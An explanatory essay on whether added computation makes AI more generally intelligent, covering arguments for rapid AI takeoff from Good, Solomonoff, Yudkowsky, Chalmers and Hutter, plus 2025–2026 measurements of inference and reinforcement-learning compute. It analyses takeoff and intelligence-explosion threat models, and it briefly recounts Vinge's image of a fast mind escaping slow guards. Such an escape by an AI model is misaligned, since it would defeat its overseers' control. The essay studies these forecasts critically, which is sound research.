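# Does more computation produce more general intelligence? The premise behind arguments for fast AI takeoff

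## The argument from computation to intelligence

Many forecasts of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the claim that more computation makes a machine more generally intelligent. Computation here means the amount of arithmetic a computer performs, and general intelligence means the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of domains, though how wide is disputed. Forecasters usually assume this link between computation and intelligence. They add that a sufficiently intelligent machine will obtain more computation, or use what it has better, so that AI could move from roughly human ability to something far beyond it within years, months or even days.

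Researchers measure computation, or compute for short, in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as adding 3.49 to 12.80. Training compute is the arithmetic a developer uses to produce an AI model, and inference compute is the arithmetic the finished model uses each time it works on a task. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the arithmetic doubles effective compute without any new chips.

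Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years.

### From Good to Chalmers

An early form of the argument was based on brain size. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Because a lizard's handicap is its small brain, he reasoned, a machine built at many times the expense would probably match a baby, and one costing a small percentage more would match a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, and science would advance faster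 than ever. In a footnote, Good considered that a brain with too many neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries do when they grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such ceiling, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Later writers quote a passage from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In this argument, greater intelligence improves design ability, which in turn produces greater intelligence. The passage does not mention size or computation, or specify whether the better design is a bigger machine, a faster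 one or a cleverer program.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff filled it in with hardware. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote *c* for the size of the computer science community, people and human-level machines together, with its starting size as 1. He wrote *x* for the computing power a dollar buys and *R* for the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

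dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money buys machines. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it, and Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of constant size would double *x* every four years. Combining the two gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because the growth of *c* depends on its own square, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. With ten thousand brain-equivalent machines priced at $100 million and spending of $10 million a year, that time is about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near the end, and expected a hundredfold growth instead. The equations also assume that a machine counts as a scientist as soon as someone buys the hardware. Solomonoff knew that this first required a general theory of problem solving, which he called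 the most critical bottleneck and expected to arrive in anywhere from one to fifty years.

In the 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. Once human-level AI systems do that work, each doubling of their speed halves the calendar time to the next, so successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. This geometric series sums to four years. Leitl (1996), in a reply on the Extropians mailing list, disputed the starting figure of two years, arguing that memory bandwidth was "rising hardly at all" and that real machines were already near saturation. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

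Other forecasters asked how much computing a brain does and when a cheap machine would do as much. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did similar work. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected home computers to reach that level before 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead counted connections between neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second in each connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations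 per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. Grace (2015) cites a figure of 10¹⁸ for a simulation of the brain's spiking neurons. The highest of these estimates is 10,000 times the lowest, but if the price of computing halves every year, that difference moves the date by only about thirteen years.

The harder question is how much the hardware would improve AI once it arrives. Moravec's evidence was historical. AI programs ran on about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990 and made little headway. The power available to them then doubled yearly, reaching 500 million by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that many researchers had avoided the fields in this record, such as chess and speech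 recognition, because processor speed limited progress there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where a faster processor might help little. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but maintained that, as things stood, computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". His evidence shows that speed mattered in the fields it had limited, but doesn't answer Hanson's objection about the others.

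Kurzweil makes the same jump from computation to intelligence, using a mathematical model that has no variable for intelligence. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, models how computing power per unit of cost and knowledge of how to build computers increase each other. Kurzweil concludes that machine intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of billions by 2050, which follows only if intelligence is measured in calculations per second. AI Impacts includes this conversion in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, its step-by-step reconstruction of the book's argument, where one step equates all living human intelligence with about 10²⁶ computations per second.

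In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, which hardware forecasts tend to conflate. A speed explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the speed of computation, as faster machines design faster processors. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence. Chalmers treats the two as logically independent and stipulates that a system that merely runs faster is not thereby more intelligent. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter later examined this stipulation at length. By these definitions, Yudkowsky's series describes only a speed explosion, while Good's 1965 passage describes an intelligence explosion. The two would reinforce each other. If a machine could, in two years of work at its own pace, produce a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and every successor could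 do the same, both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level within four calendar years, if physics allowed it.

The argument depends most on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation improves on the last by 10 percent, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level, however many generations follow. Chalmers found the thesis somewhat plausible because Turing's designs achieved much more than an average person's would have. But that is a single comparison between humans, which is weak support for a claim about many generations of machines.

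### Four premises

These writers stress different things, but a version of the argument that starts from computation needs four premises:

1. General intelligence is a quantity that systems have more or less of.
2. Adding computation raises it.
3. It rises by enough to matter.
4. The gain feeds back into more computation, or into better use of the computation there is.

Measurement alone cannot settle the first two premises, because both depend in part on what "intelligence" means. Chalmers begins by assuming a single measure of intelligence and then tries to do without it. He considers a narrower capacity, such as programming, and supposes that systems better at programming are proportionately better at making systems that program. If people can then build a machine that programs better than they do, programming ability will explode. Other abilities will increase with it only to the extent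 that they correlate with it, which Chalmers finds more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. So the argument can work without premise 1, but whether each ability people care about would also increase becomes a separate empirical question.

Premise 2 depends just as much on what "intelligence" means. Thorstad discusses a claim that the intelligence of artificial agents grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, and asks what notion of intelligence could make it true. That factor equals 25 doublings, which is what Moore's law (the historical doubling of hardware capacity every two years) yields over the same period. Measuring intelligence in operations per second makes premise 2 true by definition, but then its defenders must explain why intelligence of that kind should enable a system to design better machines. If intelligence is instead measured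 by the problems a system can solve, premise 2 needs empirical evidence.

Premises 3 and 4 depend on measured rates, but whether premise 3 holds also depends on the choice of scale. Chalmers points out that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. In computer chess, for example, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) charted programs' Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 100 points ahead should win 64 percent of the time. Over more than thirty years the ratings rose in a straight line while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially, which CITP took as evidence that exponential inputs produce only linear progress. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so the same programs improved exponentially when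 measured by the odds. The standard for "enough to matter" has to come from outside the curve. In chess it was beating the world champion, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, after what Moravec estimates was a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore.

Premise 4 depends on how strongly research output responds to better tools and better researchers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to chip progress if Intel's engineers could use only the kinds of computers available in 1998. He thought it would be very wrong to expect their progress to fall to roughly its 1998 level. If he is right, chip design depends less on fast computers than a simple feedback loop implies, at least while humans do the designing. The 1996 series concerns the case where the designers themselves run on the chips. Feedback can also come through better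 algorithms, which raise effective compute on a fixed stock of hardware. A self-sustaining rise of this kind is called a software intelligence explosion. Researchers now use growth models to try to quantify both routes. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level, and disputes only the assumed growth rates.

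### Three strengths of the second premise

"Adding computation raises intelligence" can mean three things of very different strength.

The strongest version of the claim is that enough computation is sufficient for intelligence. None of these writers states that outright. Moravec comes closest in the opening line of his book chapter *Power and Presence* (1998), where he ties the pace at which intelligent machines arrive to the growth of computing power. But he did not think hardware alone was enough. In his exchange with Hanson, he imagined dismissing all but ten of a thousand AI researchers and spending the money on supercomputers for the remaining ten. The hardware would then be powerful enough in year 14 instead of year 20, but he thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error to use it. He based his timetable on hardware because he expected a large field of engineers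 to keep up with it.

A more modest claim is that no machine will match a person without roughly a brain's worth of computation. Solomonoff held this about emulating the brain's behaviour. Kurzweil wrote that the requisite hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and hoped to get the software by scanning brains and copying their design. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought human-equivalent AI on weaker hardware a far-fetched possibility. Since the software would take many false starts, he expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, replying to Moravec, agreed that speed was one necessary condition, but recalled that Japan's fifth-generation computer project had advertised its machines' logical inferences per second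 and produced little. If the claim is right, forecasters can use it to estimate the earliest date at which a machine could match a person, but it gives them no reason to expect that computation beyond that threshold will make machines more intelligent.

An intermediate claim is that computation raises intelligence given a suitable algorithm and suitable data. Good's step from the lizard to the baby takes this form, since he assumes a working design and then scales it up. Solomonoff went further in an afterthought to the 1985 essay, claiming that multiplying a machine's processing capacity by *n* multiplies its scientific productivity by much more than *n*. He reasoned that two scientists working apart produce about twice as much as one, that two who communicate very well produce far more, and that the parts of a single large machine would have rapid access to one another in every detail.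 He offered no measurements, and Good's worry about organisations that grow too large suggests the opposite.

A fast-takeoff argument needs only the conditional claim, provided the gains are large enough, but it then depends on the algorithm. Chalmers distinguishes methods of building AI that people can easily extend to produce more intelligent systems, such as machine learning, from methods that they cannot, such as brain emulation, the close simulation of a particular brain on a computer. Beyond a certain point, a more faithful emulation is no more intelligent than the brain it copies, and extra hardware will run the same mind faster or run more copies of it.

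## Whether faster or longer thinking is greater intelligence

Chalmers stipulated that speed alone is not intelligence. Hutter tested this in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) by imagining a simulated world of software agents and asking what happens as the computer running it becomes more powerful. The answer depends on whether the extra computation goes to the agents, their surroundings or both, and on whose clock measures the result.

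### Speeding up the agent, the world or both

If a computer ran a simulated society a thousand times faster, the agents in it would notice nothing, because they would have the same thoughts and meet the same events in the same order. If they could see the outside world, people there would look slower to them, but no stupider. People looking in would see the society speed up until they could follow it only in slow-motion recordings, and later not even in those. Computing speed could grow enormously without either side seeing anything it would call an explosion of intelligence. Sandberg (2018) writes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that people notice time mostly through the change of events relative to one another, so if everything sped up equally there would be no change.

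If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations, so it makes better decisions in the same amount of external time. But it also waits longer, in its own subjective time, for new information. Hutter suspected a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information, though he found this limit "much less clear" than the one in the opposite case.

In the opposite case, only the environment speeds up, which has the same effect as slowing the agent down. Hutter gives the example of a worker whose colleagues respond very slowly. If they start to respond quickly, the worker knows more before each decision and may decide better without having changed. The gain stops once information arrives faster than the worker can process or search through it.

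Hutter also asks whether a program that takes a second to run is more intelligent than one that takes an hour but gives the same output for every input. If a faster chip does not make a program more intelligent, it is hard to see why a faster algorithm with the same outputs would. This matters for effective compute because some of its growth may only produce the same answers sooner and more cheaply.

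Hutter remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, but not because they think faster, even if nobody can pinpoint what the difference is. In 1993, Vinge had distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. He called the advantage of faster thinking "weak superhumanity", and gave the example of a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly, who would probably find a way to escape, given years of subjective time. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed, and Vinge illustrated this by asking whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would "add up to any human insight".

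### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, and it need not be faster than they are. Spending more on hardware directly increases speed and the number of minds, but it is much less obvious that it also improves their quality.

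One argument is that enough speed amounts to higher-quality intelligence. In *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list post, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. He noted that any person of normal intelligence could, with enough scrap paper, act as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation by following simple rules. A fast enough person could then work through a superintelligence's program by hand.

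Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that being able to simulate a mind does not mean sharing its understanding. An immortal person who is unable to learn linear algebra could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann on a long paper tape. The person would still not understand linear algebra, because the necessary representations would be on the tape and not in their brain. Yudkowsky adds that even an immortal mouse could pass the test of being able to simulate a Turing machine. The example also assumes that someone has already written the program that simulates von Neumann. Greater speed would run that program in less time, but someone would still have to find it first.

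If the extra computation in Hutter's simulated world is used to add agents, each agent has the same amount of computation as before, so its intelligence stays bounded. The larger society may still invent more per year, and it might grow more intelligent if considered as a single organism, just as ant colonies and beehives seem cleverer than single insects. But Hutter saw no clear evidence that decisions improve when more people take part in them.

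Yudkowsky's example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against "The World". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and five strong players coordinated or advised them. The team played far better than its best members would have alone, yet Kasparov won after 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's rough count, Kasparov had 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons) and the team had 10¹⁸. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that Kasparov was reading the team's online discussion, which weakens the evidence. Copies of an AI would also have advantages over the voters, since they could all have the best player's skills and might exchange whole trains of thought instead of words. Solomonoff relied on that kind of communication when he claimed that research output grows faster than processing capacity.

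### The case for large returns on speed

Yudkowsky argues that speed matters because it allows greater serial causal depth, his term for the number of events that can happen one after another. Somebody had to discover electricity before anybody could invent the transistor, and extra inventors could not have done both at once. On this view, the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because of a long series of discoveries, each dependent on earlier ones. Yudkowsky also judges that science gains more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, because the pace of progress stayed roughly constant as the number of scientists grew. He admits that he is judging most fields from a distance.

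Computers have great serial depth. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so a mental process that takes a second can have at most about a hundred steps in sequence, however many neurons work in parallel. A conversation that ran without pause for 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, would contain about 10¹² remarks, while a processor from 2013 carries out about 10¹⁴ operations in sequence in a day.

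Sandberg describes the same limit in terms of algorithms. One processor needs 1,023 steps to add 1,024 numbers. Enough processors working together need only ten rounds, since they can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another can't be divided this way, because each position depends on the one before. Extra processors can't shorten a task below its longest chain of dependent steps, and once they reach that limit, only faster steps help.

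The usual objection is that a fast thinker would have to wait for slow instruments. Yudkowsky grants that this already happens in some fields. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might get little more done, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking limits them more than equipment does. He therefore prefers to picture a fast AI as a civilisation shut in a box with slow internet access.

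However, Yudkowsky does not base his forecast on speed. He writes that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware. He points out that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. So even his argument for the value of speed supports only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, though that could still be very powerful.

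### Where speed turns into ability

Speed is hard to distinguish from intelligence when an agent has to act before it has finished thinking. Chess programs, for example, use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return their best answer so far, and usually return a better one if they run for longer. If a position offers about 30 legal moves, a program that examines all of them must look at about 30 times as many positions to search one move further ahead. A faster processor lets the program search further in the same time and usually play a better move, and an opponent cannot tell whether the improvement came from the processor or from a better program.

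Deadlines also resolve part of Hutter's puzzle about the two programs, because the programs give the same outputs only if people are willing to wait for the slower one. Sandberg mentions that an airbag's control unit has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. A program that took an hour to reach the right decision would be useless there. He also thinks that self-driving cars became possible around 2006 partly because computers had become fast enough to make driving decisions within seconds.

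Let *a(C)* be the quality of an agent's answer after *C* operations. If the agent performs *s* operations per second for *t* seconds, the quality is *a(st)*, so doubling its speed has the same effect as doubling its time. Both move the agent further along the same curve, whereas a better algorithm gives it a different curve. How far extra computation can improve an agent's answers depends on where its curve flattens. The curve for Vinge's dog flattens almost immediately, so a thousand years of thinking would not improve its answers.

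According to Hutter, some anytime algorithms with unlimited computation reach the best possible answer in simple, well-defined settings, usually search and planning problems. In more realistic situations, which usually require learning, they level off short of the best possible answer. Hutter also describes an idealised agent that would make optimal decisions in any situation with unlimited computation, so intelligence has an upper bound in his theory. He concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence".

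### How a model spends more computation on a problem

Developers can measure such curves with today's language models by leaving a model unchanged and letting it work for longer. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) give the usual approximation in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, which is that each token takes two operations per parameter. Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training. A model with 10 billion of them uses about 20 billion FLOP per token, so ten thousand tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, plus the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones.

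*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen et al., 2026) lists the main ways to use this inference compute. The simplest is a longer chain of reasoning, in which the model writes down intermediate results and uses them as input for the next step. This gives it the serial depth that Yudkowsky described. A developer can also sample many answers to the same question, which differ because the software picks each token partly at random, and may then take the most common one. In search, the system generates several possible next steps for an unfinished solution, scores them and continues only from the promising ones. The developer can also run finished answers through a checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, and pick one that passes.

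Some systems also look up documents or use software tools. These can supply information the model did not have, so any improvement is not due to computation alone. Niu and colleagues distinguish all such methods from those that change the model while it is in use. Spending more computation on one problem usually leaves the model unchanged, so it begins the next problem with the same abilities.

### Repeated attempts and the value of a checker

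Suppose a model makes *n* independent attempts at a problem, each with probability *p* of success, and a perfect checker recognises any correct answer. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, perfect checker | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
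| 0.1%, perfect checker | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0%, perfect checker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5%, no checker, random choice | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a hundredfold increase in computation lets it make 100 attempts, and at least one will almost certainly succeed. More attempts don't help if the chance is zero. A benchmark (a standard set of test problems) may contain both kinds of problem. If a model has a 5 percent chance on half of the problems and none on the rest, the share it can expect to solve at least once rises from 2.5 percent with one attempt per problem to almost 50 percent with 100, and then barely changes. Other problems are solvable in principle, but the computation would cost too much. A model with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt needs about 700,000 attempts to have an even chance of success.

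Much of this benefit disappears without a checker. If a model gives the right answer 5 percent of the time, a hundred attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, but a random pick from them will still be correct only 5 percent of the time. Taking the most common answer works well if the mistakes are scattered. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 20 percent of the time, that answer will almost always win a vote among the hundred attempts, so the extra computation makes the result worse than a single attempt.

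An imperfect checker also limits how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones. If 5 percent of attempts at a problem succeed, then for every 10,000 attempts the checker accepts 500 right answers and 475 wrong ones. The first answer to pass is right only about 51 percent of the time, and further attempts do not raise that figure. In practice, attempts are also not fully independent, since the same misconception may spoil all of them.

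### Longer thinking and more training

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares the returns to inference compute with those to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Ord's main evidence is a chart that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. One panel shows how o1's score on the AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, rose with reinforcement-learning compute, and the other shows how it rose with inference compute.

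Both horizontal axes are logarithmic. With about 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from roughly 20 to 80 percent. With about 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which is twice as many orders of magnitude. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate. It shows the score on another version of the contest rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord found the same slope for inference compute in one of Anthropic's models and in several OpenAI models on a test of abstract puzzles. He notes that some combinations of model and test level off below 80 percent or improve more slowly.

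Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap at first, because developers had spent so little on it. Ord estimated in November 2025 that they had already scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later increases raise the total almost in proportion. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before this cheap growth ended. Developers would then have to rely on inference compute, which they pay for every time somebody uses the model. In his view, inference compute gives a model more time to solve a problem but does not make it more intelligent.

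Ord's own data complicate that last step. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. At equal length of reasoning, the newer model scored only slightly higher. Most of the improvement came from its ability to make productive use of about 30 times as many tokens. The tokens themselves are just time, as Ord says, but the ability to keep making progress for that long belongs to the model and came from training. In the notation above, reinforcement learning raised Sonnet's curve a little and moved the point where it flattens much further out.

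*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, replies to Ord. It accepts that, for tasks a model can already solve, more inference compute often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. It adds that reinforcement learning also lets the model solve tasks that no amount of inference compute could solve before, though largely by enabling it to use longer outputs. In the earlier terms, adding inference compute is like making more attempts at *p* = 0.05, while making a new task solvable is like raising *p* from zero.

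The reply is more skeptical of the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts contain few points, and the slope depends on the training method. In one published comparison at much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. The objection about the axes is now weaker, since Ord's paper reproduces a version of the chart with relative numbers that confirm the hundredfold range. The other two objections still hold, because the ratio describes a few models from one company on a few tests, and a better training method could change it.

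Epoch AI also argues that long reasoning does not stay expensive. To score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, but each token was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. Benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them. These savings make the same answers cheaper, like the faster of Hutter's two programs, but they also make larger computing budgets affordable.

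### What larger budgets achieved in 2026

The widest test of these questions comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates advanced AI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with token budgets far above the usual ones. They added earlier results from two tests of hacking ability, which brought the total to twelve models and the largest budget to 100 million tokens. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a problem, but an automatic judge stopped it if it kept repeating itself.

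Each model made ten runs at every problem. In five runs, the software reported after each submission whether it was correct, and in the other five it only confirmed receipt. The table gives average results across the models for the five main benchmarks. The last two columns compare one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeds.

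| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
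| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains differ greatly between benchmarks. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing, and all six models had levelled off within the usual budget. The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are weaker evidence that extra computation doesn't help, because the study less than doubled budgets that were already large. All six models' TerminalBench scores were still rising at the limit, as were all ten models' scores on one set of hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems.

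McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a task's subject area matters less than whether the task lets a model use extra computation productively, through search, revision, tools or checks on its own work. They do not rule out larger gains with better methods. HealthBench may also mainly test what a model knows, leaving little for it to work out.

Comparing long and short runs is relevant to Yudkowsky's point about serial depth. Splitting the budget into ten shorter runs helped greatly on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where a model answers in words without tools. On the other three benchmarks, splitting helped only when the total budget was close to the maximum, because each run needed a lot of computation to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

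Feedback from a checker on whether answers were correct made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. From the first submission to the best, the share of runs with a correct answer rose by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without it. The effect of feedback was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro and not significant on the other three benchmarks. Without feedback, nearly all runs on four of the five benchmarks ended with computation left over because the model kept giving the same answer.

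### When longer reasoning stops helping or does harm

Even the runs without feedback gave the models some help, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. This is equivalent to having a perfect checker pick the best submission afterwards, and it means a score can never fall as a model works longer. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found the right answer kept it. A small pilot suggested that a language model can pick out the best submission well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

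McFadyen and colleagues also cite other work, including *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by Gema and colleagues (2025), showing that longer runs can lower performance. So the curve *a(C)* can turn downwards if a model does not stop in time. An anytime algorithm avoids this by keeping its best answer, but only if it can identify which answer is best.

Prucs and colleagues report a related pattern in 19 open models, which anyone can download, on five tests of mathematics and science. Accuracy levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on the easier tests and at much higher amounts on the harder ones. In 97 percent of cases the model spent more computation on its wrong answers than on its right ones. Hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, so this does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. The levelling off also does not show that a single model stops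 improving when given more time, because each point on the curves is a different model.

The comparison between generations in the institute's study is more informative, because each generation faced the same problems under the same conditions. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. Newer models solved a larger share of the problems on all six benchmarks analysed this way, and on three of them the gains were clearly concentrated among the harder problems. But they solved problems with fewer tokens on only four of the six. So between mid-2025 and spring 2026, developers were more consistent at widening the range of problems on which extra time helps than at reducing the time each problem takes. More inference compute lets a model's owner make full use of that range, but widening it has so far required a better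 model.

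## What unlimited computation would achieve in theory

Given unlimited computation, AIXI, the idealised agent in Hutter's theory, would choose the action with the highest expected reward in any world that a computer could simulate. Unlike today's models, it would not level off before reaching the best possible answer. The theory is the strongest formal support for the premise that computation raises general intelligence, because it also defines intelligence exactly, for any machine.

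### A definition of intelligence for any machine

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and responds with actions. Its environment, such as a game or the physical world, sends back observations and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Reward may come from winning at chess in one environment and from guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads up in another.

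To get a single number, Legg and Hutter combine the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and the simpler ones count for more. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. Universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is then:

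Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Under the no free lunch theorem, all methods do equally well if every problem counts the same, but the theorem does not apply to this measure because the weights are unequal.

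The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

A machine can use a lot of computation and still score badly. Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learner that records how much reward followed each action and usually repeats the best one. The learner needs hardly any computation, but it picks up easy patterns in a vast number of environments where Deep Blue would be useless.

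Computation does help when it supports a general ability. In another of their examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for then sliding down. The simple learner considers only the next reward, so it mostly rests. An agent that estimates the next two rewards has to compare more possibilities, but it climbs. The same foresight raises its score in many other environments.

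### AIXI

AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method invented in the 1960s. The method treats every computable pattern as a hypothesis and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K). After every observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof that, on any computable sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions the method makes never exceeds a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, however long the sequence is. So with unlimited computation, a single method can learn any pattern that a computer could generate.

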